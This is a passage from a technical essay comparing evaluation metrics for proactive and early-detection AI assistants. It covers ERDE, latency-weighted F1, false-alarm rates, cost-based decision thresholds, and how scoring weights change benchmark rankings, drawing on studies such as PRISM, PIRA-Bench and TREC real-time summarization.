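Scores called ERDE are not always comparable, either. *Cogniscope* (2025) gives a detection on day d an error of 1 − e^(−d/o), where o is the deadline in days, and the printed formula has no penalty for false alarms. The system scored 0.022 with a deadline of 100 days and 0.011 with one of 200. The formula gives almost the same values, 0.023 and 0.011, for the system's average detection time of 2.3 days. Doubling the deadline therefore halves the error, even though the system detects nobody sooner.

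### Latency-weighted F1

*Measuring the latency of depression detection in social media* (2018) identified several problems with ERDE and proposed latency-weighted F1 instead:

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × speed

speed = 1 − median penalty over all hits

An alert immediately after the first post has no penalty. The penalty rises towards 1 as the system reads more posts, but more slowly than ERDE's cost. Trotzek and colleagues explain that it reaches 0.5 at the median number of posts per user in the dataset. A system with an F1 of 0.60 and a median penalty of 0.10 scores 0.60 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.54.

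Latency-weighted F1 solves two of ERDE's problems. A system that never raises an alert scores 0, because its F1 is 0. The naive Bayes classifier that flagged almost everyone had an F1 of 0.24, so it cannot score higher than 0.24, however early its alerts come.

Trotzek and colleagues object that the penalty still depends on the absolute number of posts. When a contest releases posts in chunks, a program has to read many more posts before it can answer about a frequent poster than about someone who rarely posts.

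Another weakness is that the speed covers only hits, so a system can sometimes raise its score by skipping opportunities it would catch late. Suppose a system catches all four opportunities without a false alarm, with penalties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8. Its F1 is 1 and its speed is 0.55, so it scores 0.55. If it stays silent on the two slow cases, its F1 falls to 0.67, but its speed rises to 0.90 and its score to 0.60. Multiplying by F1 penalizes the missed opportunities, but not always enough to offset the gain in speed. The median can also hide long delays. If three of five hits are quick, the speed does not depend on how late the other two are.

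The 2026 eRisk depression task still uses both ERDE and latency-weighted F1. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* defines the speed in latency-weighted F1 using ERDE's steep curve with a deadline of 50, so a system whose median alert comes at round 40 gets almost the same speed as one whose median alert comes at round 2.

*Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) uses latency-weighted F1 to test programs that look for grooming in online chats. An alert in a grooming chat succeeds only if it comes at a turn with a positive label, so a program gets no credit for a lucky guess at the first greeting. Without this rule, a program that guessed before it had any evidence would score highest on speed.

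*Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* (2025) uses ERDE to train models as well as to test them. ERDE is not differentiable, so standard training methods cannot minimise it directly. The researchers instead designed a related loss that accounts for delay, and used ERDE to help select the best version of the model. Flaws in a measure used this way can affect a model's behaviour as well as its ranking.

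### StreamPro-Bench: early but reliable

ERDE and latency-weighted F1 never penalise a correct alert for coming too early, even if it was a guess. In *StreamPro*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that most video benchmarks test only how quickly a model reports something it has already seen. Their StreamPro-Bench, with 577 videos and 1,285 questions, also tests whether a model can decide early and still be right.

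Two of its seven tasks cover this ability, which the researchers call Proactive Agency. In one, the model guides a user towards a goal and must give the next instruction when the previous step is complete. In the other, it warns a visually impaired pedestrian about hazards such as kerbs, parked bicycles and low branches. The warning is due three seconds before the person would reach the hazard, an interval the researchers chose after consulting visually impaired people. Annotators worked out each warning time by assuming that the person would keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction.

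The timing score for a hazard warning is 1 at the ideal moment and falls in a straight line on either side:

timing score = 1 − timing error / τ

The tolerance τ is two seconds for early warnings and four seconds for late ones, so early warnings lose credit twice as fast. A warning one second early scores 0.50, and one a second late scores 0.75. This discourages guessing, but it can also give a less useful warning the higher score. A warning at the moment of collision is three seconds late and still scores 0.25, while one five seconds before the collision scores 0, even though it would almost certainly be more useful to a pedestrian.

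The final score accounts for misses and unnecessary responses. It multiplies each timing score by a content score, then uses the products instead of whole hits to calculate precision, recall and F1.

The best F1 for Proactive Agency was 7.6 out of 100, from a model that the researchers had trained. The same model scored 45.0 on perception and 44.4 on reasoning about the order and timing of events. Human judges who compared recorded responses in pairs ranked the models in the same order as the benchmark's F1, but they were not relying on the warnings to avoid a hazard.

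The hazard warnings also show how much the choice of measure matters. The researchers trained their model first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses.

| Hazard warnings | Timing score | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 50.1 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 4.3 |
| After the second stage | 13.6 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 6.3 |

The second stage made the model much worse on the timing score but better on F1, because the gain in precision outweighed the loss in recall. Li and colleagues note that models which respond more often tend to have higher timing scores, so the fall may largely reflect fewer responses. But the loss in recall matters to a pedestrian who cannot see the hazards. The first version might serve them better, unless its many unnecessary warnings led them to ignore it.

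## False alarms per hour and the cost of interrupting

False alarms per hour is the number of interventions that match no opportunity, divided by the hours of stream observed. Over the ten hours of the example day, Eager raises 0.8 false alarms an hour, Slow 0.2 and Cautious none. This rate is easier to picture than an F1 score, since it means that with Eager the phone buzzes needlessly about once every 75 minutes.

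The false alarm rate depends on which hours are counted. If the recording lasted 24 hours and Eager stayed silent overnight, its rate would fall to 0.33 an hour, although the user would get the same eight false alarms. For a phone assistant, dividing by waking hours is better.

Ten hours is also too short to measure a low rate well. If false alarms came at random at Slow's rate of 0.2 an hour, about one ten-hour day in seven would have none. Cautious's day without false alarms is therefore weak evidence that its false-alarm rate is lower than Slow's.

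### Precision and the false-positive rate

Precision depends on how often the user needs help. Suppose Eager catches every opportunity and raises eight false alarms every day. Its precision is 0.11 on a day with one opportunity, 0.33 with four and 0.67 with sixteen, but on all three days it raises 0.8 false alarms an hour.

The false-positive rate is the number of decisions at which the agent acted when no help was due, divided by the number of all decisions when no help was due. It depends on how finely the scorer divides the stream into decisions. The example day's 485 minutes without an open window contain 485 such decisions at one a minute and 29,100 at one a second.

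| | Eager | Cautious | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per hour | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| False-positive rate, one decision a minute | 1.6% | 0% | 0.4% |
| False-positive rate, one decision a second | 0.027% | 0% | 0.007% |

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low. While no window is open, it means 0.6 false alarms an hour for an agent that decides once a minute:

60 × 0.01 = 0.6

For an agent that decides once a second, as many video assistants do, it means 36:

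3,600 × 0.01 = 36

To match Slow's rate of 0.2 false alarms an hour, the second agent could raise only one false alarm in 18,000 decisions. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the benchmark also reports how often the agent makes a decision.

The term "false-alarm rate" does not always refer to the same quantity. Some researchers use it for the share of interventions that were false, which is one minus precision. *PersonalAlign* (2026), which tests phone agents, reports a precision of 79.9% for the agent GUI-Owl. By that definition the false-alarm rate would be 20.1%, but the paper reports 31.0%, so it must use the term differently. The test includes 100 moments at which the user needs no help, and the 31.0% is probably the share of those moments at which the agent intervened.

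### Why equal counts can hide unequal harm

Eager's alert at 08:10 probably reaches the user at home. Its alert at 10:05 comes during the clinic appointment and may interrupt a conversation with a doctor. Each counts as one false alarm. A benchmark could give them different penalties, but someone would have to label how interruptible the user was at every moment, as well as when the user needed help.

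The harm from false alarms also depends on their spacing. Eight in five minutes disrupt one activity, while eight spread over a day can disrupt eight. DQE therefore penalises scattered false alarms more. But a burst can be worse if it makes the user turn the assistant off.

Suppose the user mutes Eager after its fourth false alarm, at 11:00, and so never sees the prescription reminder or the message about the moved meeting. Eager then has two hits, two misses and four false alarms for the day, and its F1 falls from 0.50 to 0.40. But its false alarms per hour halve, to 0.4, because the user doesn't hear the later ones. A replay doesn't capture these changes, because the recorded user cannot mute Eager, and it still counts four hits.

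### How people respond to alerts

*Overview of the TREC 2016 Real-Time Summarization Track* (Lin, Roegiest and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest in which people received real alerts. TREC is a long-running series of contests for search systems. For ten days in August 2016, programs monitored Twitter's live public sample and pushed tweets on chosen topics to the phones of volunteers, mostly students. The volunteers could judge each tweet at once, leave it for later or ignore it.

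Thirteen people judged 12,115 tweets, about 12% of the maximum they could have received. Individual shares ranged from 0.4% to 46%. The person with the most alerts, up to 22,676 in ten days, judged 0.5% of them, but the person with the second most, up to 16,654, judged 23%. Someone with at most 1,619 judged only 3%. The number of alerts alone does not explain the share each person judged.

These figures show that a pushed message often gets no response, but Lin and colleagues did not measure how much the alerts disturbed the volunteers' other work. The volunteers also earned money for their judgements and could log out of the app. The contest limited each program to ten tweets per topic per day, which Lin and colleagues call a crude attempt to model fatigue.

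Tang and colleagues recommend measuring how long people take to resume their main task, how interrupted they feel, and how often they reject or ignore help. They list one study that compared conditions and measured burden directly, in which 12 people used ProMemAssist, an assistant for smart glasses, for about an hour. That was enough time to record annoyance, but not to show whether people stop listening after a month. None of this evidence gives a value for the false-alarm cost c, so benchmark designers have to choose one.

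### From costs to a decision threshold

The penalties chosen for false alarms and misses determine how sure an agent should be before it acts. Let p be the probability that an intervention now would be a hit, and let v be the value of that hit, which is 1 at the start of the window and falls later if the timing weight is above zero. A false alarm has a penalty of c, and a miss has a penalty of m.

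If the agent acts, its expected score is

p × v − (1 − p) × c

If it stays silent, it loses m whenever help was due, so its expected score is

−p × m

Acting is better when the first expression is larger than the second. Rearranging gives the decision threshold:

p > c / (c + v + m)

The table shows some thresholds for invented costs, with v = 1.

| | False-alarm cost | Miss cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
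| Reminder at home | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Reminder during the appointment | 3 | 1 | 0.60 |
| School's call during the appointment | 3 | 10 | 0.21 |

With these costs, an agent at home should act even when it is probably wrong. Acting at a probability of 0.25 would produce an average of three false alarms for every hit, but the benefit of the hit would still outweigh the harm of the false alarms. During the appointment, the agent should hold back an ordinary reminder but let the school's call through on much weaker evidence.

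The probability has to be the chance that acting now would score a hit. At 08:55, an agent may be almost certain that the user needs a clinic reminder, but the window has not opened yet, so the probability of a hit is close to zero.

The formula also assumes that an agent that stays silent now cannot act later. Suppose the agent at home will know for certain in ten minutes whether help is due, and a hit at that point will still score 0.9. The expected score for staying silent now is then 0.9p instead of −p, and the threshold for acting at once rises from 0.20 to 0.83. An agent that ignores the option to wait will interrupt too often.

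Tang and colleagues also give a general version for an assistant with more than two options. Each option's expected score is a straight line in p, and the agent picks the option with the highest score. Suppose the phone can also show a silent badge, which scores −0.1 if the user did not need it and 0.6 if they did. With the values for a reminder at home, the agent should do nothing below a probability of about 0.06, show the badge between 0.06 and 0.50, and make a sound above 0.50. Without the badge, the threshold for the sound is 0.20.

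### PRISM: estimating need and acceptance

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built an agent around a threshold of this kind. It estimates two probabilities: that the user needs help, and that the user would accept the offer. It speaks if

P(accept) ≥ c / (c + P(need) × m)

If the penalty for a miss is twice that for a false alarm, the agent makes an offer only when the chance of acceptance is at least 36% if the probability of need is 0.9, or 71% if it is 0.2. These thresholds don't include a separate value for a hit because every correct decision has a penalty of zero. A false alarm is penalized only if the user would reject the offer, so an unnecessary offer that the user accepts has no penalty.

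When the first estimate falls within 0.1 of the threshold, the model reasons longer before deciding. This happened in about 11% of cases. This approach gave an F1 of 88.15%, compared with 83.09% for quick decisions alone and 86.79% for slow reasoning every time. The slowest 5% of responses took at least 196 milliseconds, compared with 312 milliseconds when the model always used slow reasoning.

Fu and colleagues built the agent by training Qwen3-8B on 1,800 examples produced by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on 233 events from ProactiveBench, which covers coding, writing and daily life. They used a majority vote of three language models to judge whether the user needed help and would accept the offer. On a sample of 229 events, this vote matched the majority view of seven volunteers 89.1% of the time.

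| | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier ProactiveBench agent (Qwen2-7B) | 49.78% | 100% | 50.22% | 66.47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.35% | 98.12% | 27.64% | 83.28% |
| PRISM | 77.05% | 98.88% | 22.94% | 86.61% |

The abstract reports that PRISM reduced false alarms by 22.78% and improved F1 by 20.14%. The F1 figure is the gain over the earlier agent in percentage points. The false-alarm figure does not match the table, where the rate fell by 27.28 points, a relative drop of 54%. The gains over PRISM's own teacher were much smaller, at 4.7 points on false alarms and 3.3 on F1.

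PRISM's false-alarm rate is one minus precision. The drop in this rate did not come from the agent intervening less often. The published percentages, including an accuracy of 76.39%, correspond to 178 hits, 53 false alarms and two misses among the 233 events. PRISM therefore intervened at 231 events and was wrong to stay silent at the other two. DeepSeek-R1's figures correspond to 217 interventions and 13 correct silences.

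The improvement probably came from better suggestions. An intervention counts as a hit only if the judges think the user would accept it, so a more useful offer at the same moment can turn a false alarm into a hit. This benefits the user but does not reduce the number of interruptions. ProactiveBench scores separate events, so its results do not give false alarms per hour.

### PRISM's costs and its benefit-burden curve

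When Fu and colleagues raised PRISM's penalty for a false alarm from 0.25 to 1.2 times the penalty for a miss, recall fell from 100% to 89.62% and the false-alarm rate fell from 29.59% to 23.17%. F1 stayed between 83.6% and 84.5%, so F1 alone would hardly show the difference between an eager setting and a cautious one.

A threshold based on costs also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. With the untrained model, a fixed threshold of 0.5 gave an F1 of 80.74%. A threshold based on the two costs alone gave 46.83%, and one that also used the estimate of need gave 70.29%. Fu and colleagues attribute these lower scores to poor calibration. In a separate test, rescaling the trained model's estimates reduced the average calibration error for need from 21.5 to 12.2 percentage points. An error of that size could still put many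 decisions on the wrong side of a threshold.

The paper summarises performance over many cost settings by plotting benefit against burden as the miss cost changes and reporting the area under the curve. The main text defines burden as the false-alarm rate, and benefit as the gain over an agent that always stays silent, after subtracting the costs of errors. The appendix instead defines burden as the share of events at which the agent speaks, and benefit as the model's own estimate of acceptance, so an overconfident model gets a higher score.

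The threshold in the appendix also rises with the need for help when it should fall, apparently because of an algebraic error in the derivation. If a miss is weighted twice as heavily as a false alarm, the threshold requires a 64% chance of acceptance when the probability of need is 0.9, and 29% when it is 0.2. The error may affect only the curve, since PRISM did speak less when false alarms were penalized more heavily, as the correct formula predicts.

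The published areas do not fit the appendix formula. Under that formula, no event can add more to the benefit than to the burden, so the area cannot exceed 50%, but Fu and colleagues report 88.52%. Until they explain the calculation, the precision and recall figures are better evidence than the curve.

### Normalised false alarms in PIRA-Bench

Chai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *PIRA-Bench*, test whether a model can work out what a phone or computer user will want next from a series of screenshots. The benchmark has 100 recordings, with about 32 screenshots each. Some contain only aimless browsing, and the model should suggest nothing. Chai and colleagues take the average number of suggestions in these recordings, x, and convert it into a score:

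normalised false alarms = 1 / (1 + ln(1 + x))

A higher score is better, despite the name. A model that makes no false suggestions scores 1, and the final score is this figure multiplied by F1 on the other recordings. The averages in the first column below are calculated from the published scores. PIRF, the researchers' own framework, keeps a list of the user's possible tasks and deletes those that no longer apply.

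| | False suggestions per recording | Normalised false alarms | F1 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.0 | 31.31% | 40.75% | 12.76% |
| GPT-5.2 with PIRF | 2.6 | 43.90% | 54.68% | 24.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8 | 49.61% | 45.08% | 22.36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with PIRF | 2.3 | 45.39% | 56.58% | 25.68% |
| Seed-1.8 with PIRF | 1.7 | 50.36% | 55.71% | 28.05% |
| People | 0.04 | 96.23% | 93.89% | 90.35% |

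Because of the logarithm, the first false suggestion lowers the score by far the most, from 100% to 59%. Going from eight false suggestions to twenty lowers it only from 31% to 25%. Chai and colleagues argue that people notice each additional error less. That may be true of a list of suggestions on a screen, but if alerts make a sound, the eighth false one could make the user switch the assistant off.

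The conversion also makes results look closer than they are. Chai and colleagues describe Seed-1.8 as rarely making false suggestions, yet it made 1.7 per recording in which it should have made none, about 40 times as many as people did. PIRF improved Gemini's final score even though false suggestions rose from 1.8 to 2.3, because F1 rose by more. Publishing the raw count next to the score would show both facts, and publishing the length of the recordings would let readers calculate an hourly rate.

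In another experiment, Chai and colleagues removed the irrelevant screenshots from the recordings that contained tasks. GPT-5.2 with PIRF had a precision of 92.23% without those screenshots and 50.52% with them, while recall hardly changed. A benchmark that leaves out irrelevant activity would miss most of these errors.

### Days on which nothing should be sent

After the ten-day 2016 TREC contest, official assessors checked the tweets for 56 topics. They found no relevant tweet for 131 of the 560 combinations of topic and day. The organisers call these silent days. A program that never sent anything, which they call the empty run, was therefore right 23% of the time, and its rank depended on how much credit the score gave for sending nothing on silent days.

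Lin and colleagues gave a highly relevant tweet 1 point, a relevant one 0.5, and an irrelevant or repeated one 0. Their expected gain score is the day's total points divided by the number of tweets sent. Its two versions, EG-1 and EG-0, differ only on silent days. Their gain minus pain score instead subtracts a penalty from the total for each tweet that got 0 points.

| | Score for sending nothing on a silent day | Empty run's score | Empty run's rank among 42 |
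|---|---|---|---|
| EG-1 | 1 | 0.2339 | 17th |
| EG-0 | 0 | 0 | joint last |
| Gain minus pain | 0 | 0 | 1st |

The best run on EG-1, the main measure, scored 0.2698, only slightly more than the empty run. Silent days on which it correctly sent nothing contributed 82% of that score. The run that ranked first on EG-0, which does not penalise tweets sent on silent days, ranked 37th on EG-1. It sent 2,236 tweets on the assessed topics, about four per topic per day.

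*The Effects of Latency Penalties in Evaluating Push Notification Systems* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2016) found a similar pattern in the previous year's contest. Most programs did not beat the empty run's EG-1 score of 0.2471. The two versions of the score had no discernible relationship.

Tan and colleagues see a case for each version. Rewarding silence makes sense for someone who follows many topics and does not want too many alerts. But a user cannot tell whether a quiet day was a success or a failure, because they never learn what the program could have sent. The researchers conclude that only user studies could settle the question.

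Gain minus pain avoids part of this dispute because it gives no credit for silence and deducts points for an unwanted tweet on any day. It is the cost formula from the threshold calculation with the miss cost set to zero. The organisers tried three weightings, and the empty run came first under all three because every other run scored below zero. Even under the most lenient weighting, a highly relevant tweet earned only about twice as many points as an irrelevant one lost, so a program should have sent a tweet only if the tweet had more than a 34% chance of being highly relevant. Someone who would be seriously harmed by missing a tweet would need a different score.

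Hubert, Moreno and colleagues (2017) also point out, in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About TREC RTS*, that under EG-1 a program scores zero for a silent day if it sends one tweet, and sending more brings no further penalty. The 2017 contest switched to EG-p, which takes off a tenth of a point for each tweet. They also note that silent days differ between programs. If the only relevant tweets on Tuesday repeat Monday's news, Tuesday is silent for a program that sent the news on Monday, but not for one that missed it.

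EG-1 also favours programs that send very little. Hubert and colleagues cut the 2016 runs down to a fixed number of tweets per topic per day and found that lower limits gave higher average scores. In 2017 they entered a program that sent only the first tweet of the day containing all the search terms. It came second in the volunteers' judgements and fourth in the official assessment.

The contest's separate measure of delay had a common weakness, which is that it covered only hits, here meaning tweets that earned any credit. One 2016 run sent 173 tweets on the assessed topics and earned no credit for any of them, yet the results list its mean and median delay as zero seconds.

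Reusing the contest data can also leave false alarms uncounted. The scoring program ignored any tweet missing from its files, although most such tweets were probably irrelevant. Hubert and colleagues removed each run's unique tweets from the files in turn, as if that run had never taken part, and scored it again. On average, the runs rose 2.1 places. When the researchers added every tweet from the ten days to the file of dates, so that unjudged tweets counted as irrelevant, the runs instead fell an average of 0.6 places.

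## How the weights decide which agent ranks first

To publish a single ranking, a benchmark has to combine hits, delays, misses and false alarms. The simplest combined score adds up the rewards for hits and subtracts a penalty for each error:

score = rewards for hits − c × false alarms − m × misses

The penalty for a false alarm is c, the penalty for a miss is m, and each hit earns 1 − λ × its position in the window. These three weights overlap, although they look like separate choices.

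### Why a higher miss cost acts like a lower false-alarm cost

Suppose first that every hit earns the same reward R, however late it comes in the window. The stream has N opportunities, and an agent has H hits and F false alarms. It therefore has N − H misses, and its score is

R × H − c × F − m × (N − H) = (R + m) × H − c × F − m × N

The last term is the same for every agent, so it cannot affect the ranking. Dividing the rest by R + m, which is positive, doesn't change the order either:

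H − [c / (R + m)] × F

The penalties therefore affect the ranking only through the ratio c/(R + m), which is the number of hits that one false alarm cancels out. With R = 1, a benchmark with m = 1 and c = 0.5 and one with m = 3 and c = 1 both have a ratio of 0.25, so they always rank agents the same way even though they give different scores. Raising the miss penalty m from 1 to 3 affects the ranking the same way as halving the false-alarm penalty c. With a flat reward, Numenta's profile for few misses would rank detectors just as its standard profile would with a false-alarm weight of 0.073 instead of 0.11.

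The same ratio, r, determines the decision threshold, because the formula from the previous section can be written as r/(1 + r). At a ratio of 0.25, an agent should act when the chance of a hit is above 0.20.

Provost and Fawcett derive the equivalent result for classifiers in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. They use error rates instead of counts, so they multiply the cost ratio by the number of negative cases per positive case. How often help is needed can therefore change the ranking even if the costs stay the same. Suppose Eager catches every opportunity and Cautious catches half, but Eager raises eight more false alarms a day. On a day with four opportunities, Eager's two extra hits outweigh its extra false alarms only if the ratio is below 0.25. On a day with sixteen, Eager has eight extra hits, and the ratio only has to be below 1. A test stream with unusually many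 opportunities therefore favours agents that act often.

*The Tile* (Piérard, Halin and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect with a toy example. One classifier correctly labels 70% of positive cases and 70% of negative ones, and another correctly labels 80% and 50%. A third always answers "no", and a fourth always answers "yes". The always-"no" classifier has the highest accuracy when 20% of cases are positive, the first classifier when 50% are, and the always-"yes" classifier when 80% are.

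When λ is above zero, late hits score less, and the ranking depends on two ratios, c/(1 + m) and λ/(1 + m). Raising the miss penalty m then also makes lateness matter less, because even a very late hit avoids the entire penalty.

### The map of winners

With m = 1, the scores for the example day are:

- Eager: 4 − 0.2λ − 8c
- Cautious: −0.33λ
- Slow: 4 − 3.55λ − 2c

The number in front of λ is the agent's total lateness, the sum of its hits' positions in their windows. Cautious has no constant term because its two misses cancel its two hits. The table shows the false-alarm weights at which each agent ranks first.

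| Timing weight λ | Eager first | Slow first | Cautious first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | c between 0 and 2 | c above 2 |
| 0.25 | c below 0.14 | 0.14 to 1.60 | above 1.60 |
| 0.5 | below 0.28 | 0.28 to 1.20 | above 1.20 |
| 0.75 | below 0.42 | 0.42 to 0.79 | above 0.79 |
| 0.9 | below 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.55 | above 0.55 |
| 1 | below 0.52 | never | above 0.52 |

The range of c in which Slow ranks first shrinks as the lateness weight λ rises, and disappears at λ ≈ 0.92, where all three agents tie at c ≈ 0.52. With no change in the agents' behaviour, Eager ranks first at λ = 1 and c = 0.1, Slow at λ = 0 and c = 1, and Cautious at λ = 1 and c = 1. A developer could defend any of these settings, which is a good reason to choose the weights before seeing the results.

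The map also depends on the miss penalty, m. At λ = 1, Slow never leads when m = 1, but it leads for any c between 0.56 and 2.39 when m = 3, because each of its late hits then avoids a larger penalty.

Uncertainty about the costs matters only if the plausible values fall on both sides of a boundary. At λ = 0, the same agent wins whether c is 0.1 or 1.9. At λ = 1, raising c from 0.50 to 0.53 puts Cautious ahead of Eager. Provost and Fawcett give an example in which a false alarm costs between $10 and $20, a miss costs between $200 and $250, and there are five negative cases for each positive one. The same classifier is best throughout that range. Over a wider range of costs, three classifiers are each best in some part of the range.

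### What weights cannot do

If one agent has at least as many hits as another, no more total lateness and no more false alarms, it scores at least as high with any non-negative weights. If it is also strictly better on at least one of these components, it dominates the other.

None of the three example agents dominates another on all three components. Eager has the least lateness, Cautious has the fewest false alarms, and Slow has as many hits as Eager with a quarter of the false alarms. But at λ = 0 lateness doesn't count, so Slow dominates Eager, and Eager never leads in the first row of the map.

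An agent can also be undominated and still never win. Suppose the example day happens twice and a fourth agent takes part.

| Over two days | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 0 |
| Fourth agent | 5 | 2 |
| Slow | 8 | 4 |

The fourth agent has more hits than Cautious and fewer false alarms than Slow, so neither dominates it. With a flat reward, it beats Cautious only if a false alarm cancels less than half a hit, and it beats Slow only if a false alarm cancels more than one and a half hits. These conditions can't both hold, so no choice of c and m puts it first.

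A graph of hits against false alarms shows why. The straight line from Cautious to Slow passes through six hits at two false alarms, and the fourth agent lies below it, with five hits at two false alarms. The line is part of the convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points. Provost and Fawcett prove that a classifier can have the lowest cost under some set of linear costs only if it lies on the upper-left edge of the hull. They also show that randomly switching between two classifiers can achieve any point on the line between them. Here, behaving like Cautious on one day and like Slow on the other would give six hits and two false alarms, which beats the fourth agent.

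Slow disappears from the map at λ = 1 for the same reason. An agent that behaved like Eager one day in four and like Cautious the other three would average two false alarms a day, the same as Slow, but it would average 0.70 points a day before the false-alarm penalty, compared with Slow's 0.45.

Perhaps only a few agents can rank first, whatever the weights. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Understanding Performances of Two-Class Classifiers* (Halin, Piérard and colleagues, 2024) compares 74 models that separate people and vehicles from the background in driving images. It varies the importance of both kinds of correct answer and both kinds of error. Only four models ranked first under any setting, and all four lay on the hull.

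### F1, products and hard limits

F1 is nonlinear because a false alarm cancels a larger fraction of a hit when the agent's F1 is higher. In the notation above, F1 = 2H/(H + F + N). Cautious has an F1 of 0.67, and one more hit with two more false alarms would leave it unchanged, so at that level each false alarm cancels half a hit. A false alarm cancels a third of a hit at an F1 of 0.50 and two thirds at 0.80.

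F1 therefore penalises false alarms less when an agent is weak. An extra intervention raises the expected F1 if its chance of turning a miss into a hit is more than half the current F1. An agent with an F1 of 0.30 gains by intervening whenever that chance is above 15%, while one with an F1 of 0.80 needs a chance above 40%. On the example day, the combined score ranks the agents in the same order as F1 when λ = 0, m = 1 and c is between 0.5 and 2.

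When a score is the product of two measures, raising either measure by 10% raises the score by 10%. In PIRA-Bench, Chai and colleagues multiply F1 by their normalised false-alarm score. Among the models that used their PIRF framework, GPT-5.2 had the highest recall, at 84.54%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it on both F1 and the false-alarm score, so no product or weighted sum of the two could rank GPT-5.2 first.

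The contest for first place was between Gemini, which had the best F1, and Seed-1.8, which had the best false-alarm score. Seed won with the two factors weighted equally, and it would still win if the false-alarm score were raised to any power above 0.15 before the multiplication. Gemini would win only at lower powers, where false alarms count for very little.

A hard limit disqualifies any agent that exceeds it. With a limit of one false alarm a day, Eager and Slow are disqualified, and Cautious wins whatever the other weights. If the limit is two and false alarms within it carry no penalty, Slow wins even with λ = 1 and m = 1, where no value of the false-alarm penalty could put it first. With a limit of eight, Eager wins whenever λ is above zero.

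Hard limits can therefore favour agents that lie below the hull. If agents may raise at most two false alarms over the two days, the fourth agent beats Cautious by five hits to four, and Slow is disqualified. Alternating between Cautious and Slow would still be better, with six hits. But if the limit were one false alarm per day, the alternating agent would break it on the day it behaved like Slow.

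A limit can also make the ranking depend on a single event, which is risky in a stream as short as ten hours. Without its false alarm at 11:10, Slow would meet the limit of one a day and move from disqualified to first.

Limits make more sense for actions that the user has not authorised. Tang and colleagues argue that a penalty is not enough for these, because a large enough expected benefit could outweigh it. They treat interruptions as a burden that the agent must keep within a budget. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, multiplies an average of several measures by a penalty for misuse, and gives zero to an agent that uses data it was not allowed to have.

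### When agents can reset their thresholds

The map of winners assumes that each agent behaves the same way whatever the scoring weights. But an agent such as PRISM, which Fu and colleagues designed to calculate its decision threshold from those weights, may act differently when a benchmark changes them. The ranking then compares curves instead of points, because each agent can produce a range of results by changing its threshold.

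Suppose Eager also has a strict setting that raises no false alarms but misses the moved meeting. Its other three hits come at the same times as before. With m = 1, this setting scores 2 − 0.15λ. Eager may use whichever setting scores higher, while Cautious and Slow stay as they are.

| | Before Eager can change its setting | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | Slow first up to c = 2, then Cautious | Slow first up to c = 1, then Eager |
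| λ = 1 | Eager first up to c ≈ 0.52, then Cautious | Eager always first |

At λ = 1, the rank reversal between Eager and Cautious disappears. At λ = 0, a new reversal appears between Eager and Slow, whereas previously Eager could not beat Slow at any false-alarm cost. For a given λ and m, each setting's score plotted against c is a straight line, and a perfectly tuned agent follows whichever of its lines is highest. *Technical Note* (2011) describes the same construction for classifiers, but uses costs instead of scores, so the best classifier follows the lowest line.

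Real agents do not choose their thresholds perfectly, and how they choose them can determine the ranking. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, compared a naive Bayes model with a decision tree under three threshold rules. They averaged each model's loss over all relative weights of the two kinds of error, and a lower average is better.

| Threshold rule | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
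|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Match the threshold to the cost balance | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Match the share of positive answers to the cost balance | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model was better at ranking cases by likelihood, but its probabilities were less accurate. This did no harm under the third rule, which uses only the ranking. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that expected loss depends on both the model and its threshold rule. The third rule would be harder to apply in an assistant, which cannot compare an event at 09:00 with those later in the day. It would have to estimate a threshold from earlier days.

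Changing the weights may have little effect on which methods lead if the methods can be retuned. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, tested methods at eleven weightings of errors against delay, and retuned those that could adapt. On 77 datasets, the same four methods led at almost every weighting. One was a simple baseline that answers as soon as its confidence passes a threshold. Two methods that ignored the weights always answered about halfway through the series, and the leading methods could beat them on both speed and accuracy.

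Changing the form of the costs had more effect. Renault and colleagues tried a setting in which a missed problem cost 100 times as much as a false alarm and the cost of delay rose exponentially. The ECONOMY method, which estimates future costs before deciding whether to wait, was the best overall in this setting, and the simple baseline dropped out of the leading group. This test used different datasets, but those datasets had produced much the same ranking as the first 77 under the original costs, so the new costs and the rarer problems in the altered datasets probably explain most of the change.

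To compare agents fairly, evaluators must also tune each one on data separate from the test stream. Otherwise, an agent with many possible settings is more likely to have one that happens to suit the test stream. Tang and colleagues recommend publishing results across a range of thresholds instead of only the best one. For each threshold, readers should see how often the agent would intervene and how much harm its interventions would do on average.

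### Reporting more than one ranking

Recalculating a benchmark's main ranking with other formulas shows how much the ranking depends on the original one. *DMAIC-Bench* did this with 11 other combinations of the same components. Some used a different kind of average, some dropped a penalty, and one gave misuse four times the weight. The same agents stayed in the top three, the leader never changed, and no agent moved more than two places. This is good evidence that the choice of formula did not decide the result. The ranking for the example day would not stay this stable under the same test.

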